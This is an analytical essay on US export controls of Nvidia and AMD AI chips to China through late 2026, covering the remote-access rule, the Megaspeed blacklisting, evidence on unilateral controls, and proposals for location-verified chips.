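Very few of the approved chips arrived at first. Licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its third quarter totaled $2.4 billion, which would buy 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, about 11% of the number approved. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips, and Deccan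 Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue forecast includes no more of these sales.

The H200 decision is a poor test of whether selling chips to China keeps it dependent on them. Beijing kept most of the chips from Chinese developers, so it is unclear whether they would still have preferred Nvidia if they had been free to buy.

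### The rule of November 2026

The earlier restrictions let Chinese companies rent banned chips abroad. BIS had ruled in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

On November 16, 2026, BIS released its rule on remote access, which sets how much computing a data centre can rent to Chinese-headquartered companies before its chip suppliers need a licence. Morrison Foerster describes two provisions against evasion. The rule counts connected data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work over several of them. An operator that buys chips for a permitted customer also needs a licence to hand them to a Chinese one later. Data centres that already serve Chinese-headquartered companies above the limit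 have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would divert chips. In effect, the administration brought back a small part of the worldwide licensing it had abandoned in 2025.

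BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule. An American agency normally publishes a proposal and considers public comments before putting a rule into force. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency may revise it after reading the comments. Comments on this one are due by January 19, 2027. Johnson explains that BIS relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice. The procedure suits chip restrictions because buyers get less warning and so have less time to stockpile. It also makes revision easier, since companies can point out mistakes and loopholes while the agency still expects to make changes.

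The interim final rule procedure doesn't require BIS to measure anything or to complete the rulemaking. The diffusion framework was an interim final rule, and most of it remained in the regulations long after BIS stopped enforcing it. The companies that comment know a great deal about compliance costs but much less about the effects on Chinese laboratories. BIS also used the interim procedure for its December 2024 restrictions, but it issued the H200 rule, which loosened restrictions, as a final rule.

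A week later, on November 23, BIS added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed had sent restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

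So far, the public evidence supports only suspicion of diversion. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that American and Singaporean investigations are continuing.

As of early December, the listing was the latest significant step. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit on November 19 left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, and the two governments have until January 10 to extend their trade truce, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

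### What happened when Washington acted before its allies

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines the effect of American restrictions using monthly export data from the main chip-producing economies for January 2017 to August 2024. It compares exports targeted in four rounds of restrictions, from June 2020 to November 2023, with similar exports that weren't targeted.

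American chip exports to China fell by 21%. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, but those of other countries rose by an average of 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year above the earlier level. The EU's equipment exports to China rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%, and Singapore's also rose. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that unilateral American restrictions unintentionally sent Chinese buyers to suppliers in other countries.

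American equipment exports held steady, so the extra European and Japanese machines mostly added to Chinese factories' American purchases rather than replacing them. This suggests that the factories were also expanding and stockpiling. The timing fits this explanation. Exports from the other countries began to rise clearly about eight months after a restriction. For the October 2022 restriction, that was June 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands had announced their own controls but not yet applied them. Singapore's increase may also include machines that American companies build there.

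Trade categories are a crude guide to what China gained, because they don't separate machines for making the most advanced chips from machines for making the simple chips in washing machines. Much of the extra equipment may have gone to factories that Washington wasn't trying to stop. The 21% fall in US chip exports is also weak evidence about AI chips, because Nvidia ships most of its AI chips from Taiwan. Taiwan was the only other economy in the study whose exports of chips and equipment to China fell.

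The United States imposed its October 2022 controls without Japan and the Netherlands, its two most important partners, and reached an agreement with them in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. The Dutch government did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September, but let the company deliver under existing licences until the end of the year. In October, BIS claimed authority over some slightly older ASML machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024, and the United States exempted both countries from the wider equipment rules it issued in December.

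Allied controls did not stop the increase in other countries' equipment exports within the period studied. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that these exports rose by 28% after the October 2022 restrictions and by 74.2% after those of November 2023, when both allies' controls were already in force. The allies had restricted only some advanced machines, and Chinese buyers had good reason to expect more restrictions.

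Bonnet and colleagues suggest that governments would do better to coordinate. Their results support at least the narrower advice to settle terms with allies before announcing any restrictions. After the American rules came in, Chinese factories had nine to eleven months to buy Japanese and Dutch machines, and they probably did.

### Was this experimentation?

Officials rarely say whether they adopted a measure partly to learn from it, but we can ask what they could have known about the old rule when they changed it.

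| Revision | New evidence about the earlier rule | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei rule widened, August 2020 | Huawei could still buy chips that others had designed | Relations with Beijing had worsened |
| New chip thresholds, October 2023 | Nvidia had redesigned its chips to fit the old ones | Allies had begun to restrict equipment |
| Diffusion framework dropped, May 2025 | None, because most of it had not yet applied | A new president, and protests from industry and allies |
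| H20 allowed again, July 2025 | Almost none after three months | Rare-earth shortages, a trade deal and lobbying by Nvidia |
| H200 allowed, January 2026 | Claims that Huawei was catching up | A trade truce, lobbying and a share of the revenue |
| Remote access restricted, November 2026 | Years of reports about rented chips | The Nvidia affair and the midterm elections |

The first two revisions suggest that officials were learning, at least about loopholes, because each corrected a specific failure they had seen. Officials had little new evidence for three of the four later changes, so something else must explain those.

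Trade bargaining best explains the return of the H20. The months between April and July 2025 were too short to learn whether the ban was slowing Chinese AI, because training and releasing a new model takes longer. But in that time China cut off rare earths and then agreed to a deal. The 2018 ZTE decision also came during trade talks. Bargaining doesn't easily explain the rule on remote access, which BIS released three days before Trump met Xi. The rule might have been meant as an extra concession to offer, but Trump doesn't seem to have traded it away at the summit.

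Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered too, though the company's interest in looser limits doesn't make its case for them wrong. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, pressed Washington to loosen the limits and won Trump's approval for H200 sales, as MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve the licences faster. Rhodium Group cites reports that BIS delayed the Megaspeed listing for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted the bureau to act. But Nvidia failed to prevent the H20 ban or the rule on remote access.

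The money is the least convincing explanation. If the government received 25% of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in third-quarter sales, it made $600 million, about what it collects in an hour. The payment may have helped Trump present the sales as a good deal. It also gives the government a small financial reason to continue them, regardless of how much they help Chinese AI.

The change of president clearly contributed to the end of the diffusion framework, which the outgoing administration had left for its successor to enforce. But a change of president can't explain the H20 decisions, because the same administration banned the chip and then allowed it. The two parties have also agreed more than their disputes suggest. Trump's first administration restricted Huawei's access to chips, Biden's restricted all of China's, and Trump's second has now restricted access to rented chips.

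The Nvidia affair of November 2026 affected the latest rule's timing more than its content. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Huang resigned after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and that BIS issued the rule the following week. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

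Yet the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), described the rule as "long-awaited", and its 132 pages must have taken more than a few days to write. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the department answer its critics. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that China had been exploiting the loophole "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The evidence had therefore been available for some time, and Washington chose when to act on it for political reasons.

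In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. BIS normally writes export rules itself, so the officials who had pushed for stricter enforcement apparently took over the work from the agency that had been approving H200 licences.

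On this evidence, the US government was experimenting only in a loose sense. Until early 2025, it mostly corrected rules that Chinese buyers or American sellers had found ways around. After that, trade talks, lobbying and scandal influenced the timing and direction of the changes more than any measured result did.

### What Washington learned, and what Chinese buyers learned

American officials became much better at writing restrictions. They now know that sellers will design products to fit a threshold, that companies on the restricted list will buy through others, and that announcing a ban in advance leads to stockpiling. These lessons were relatively easy to learn because a redesigned chip or a disguised order turns up within months and clearly shows what went wrong.

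Officials learned far less about whether denial was working, partly because Washington usually changed several things at once. Within two weeks, the October 2022 package restricted chips, machines and the work of American engineers. The December 2024 restrictions covered memory, equipment and 140 organisations. If Chinese output falls short in 2027, analysts won't be able to say which restriction was responsible. AI also changed between one rule and the next, which suddenly made the H20's good memory more valuable.

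Officials also rarely said beforehand what result would count as a success, and they repeated this mistake with the latest rule. BIS did not estimate how much computing Chinese companies were renting (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026), so it has no baseline of its own for judging the rule's effect.

Meanwhile, Chinese buyers learned not to rely on American permission.

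| Nvidia chip | Why American rules allowed it | Period | What ended or limited sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Slower links between chips | Late 2022 to October 2023 | New American thresholds |
| H20 | Slower arithmetic | Early 2024 to April 2025 | An American licence requirement |
| H20 again | A licence and a 15% payment | From July 2025 | Beijing discouraged purchases |
| H200 | A licence and a 25% payment | January to November 2026 | Beijing held back imports, then Nvidia stopped shipping |

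None of these arrangements lasted much more than a year, but a company that plans a data centre and writes software for it needs a supply that lasts longer. Many companies sensibly bought chips early, rented them abroad and kept a Chinese supplier in reserve. When Beijing approved some H200 deliveries in August 2026, James judged that it was already too late for Nvidia to win back a market that had turned to domestic chips.

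This hedging also makes future experiments less informative. In 2021, Washington could have observed how Chinese companies behaved when they expected to keep buying American chips. Now they will treat any new permission to buy them as temporary, so a trial of looser rules will probably show less dependence on Nvidia than a lasting policy would produce.

### Proposals for learning more

The most detailed proposal would make access to chips depend on features that show their location. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would let each company in a country with a high risk of smuggling import the equivalent of up to 200 H100s a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. The 1,700 limit came from an exception in the diffusion framework, but BIS could apply the same idea to the five countries that now need licences.

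The simplest such feature measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Guangzhou, some 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur. A faster response proves that the chip isn't in Guangzhou. A smuggler can take the chip offline, but Burga points out that the lack of a response would alert investigators.

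Burga would require location checks starting 60 days after publication and, after ten months, features that make a chip less useful for banned work. Exporters would report regularly, and BIS could withdraw approval if someone defeated the protection. This would give officials steady data on chip leakage, which they now have to piece together from court cases and leaked information. But a simple comparison of chips with and without the features would mislead them, because smugglers would choose the chips without them.

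Conditional access has precedents. In 2024 BIS introduced a programme that lets trusted data centres receive restricted chips if they meet conditions. Since 2016 it has also exempted sensitive data from export rules if companies encrypt it well enough, and Burga notes that all the big American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. The main obstacle is a lack of staff at BIS, which Burga describes as "chronically underfunded and understaffed". Burga would make chip companies pay for testing their own features.

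Data on smuggling still wouldn't show whether denying China advanced chips slows its progress in AI. To find out, officials would have to state a measurable aim in advance and set a date for checking it. The House Select Committee's proposal to cap China's computing power at 10% of America's is one of the few official proposals that include a number. The closest thing the latest rule has to a review date is its January comment deadline, which falls before data centres have to comply.

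The rule could still supply some of the missing figures. Data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have to apply for licences by mid-February 2027, so BIS could publish the total as a starting point. Operators who hide their customers won't apply, but officials could compare the total with private estimates of the whole market to get some idea of how many are missing.

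Washington could also write down its forecasts before it acts. Rhodium Group, for example, projects a twelvefold gap in computing power in 2027 under strict enforcement and a sevenfold gap under dealmaking. BIS could say now how it will measure the gap at the end of 2027 and which result would persuade it to change the rule.
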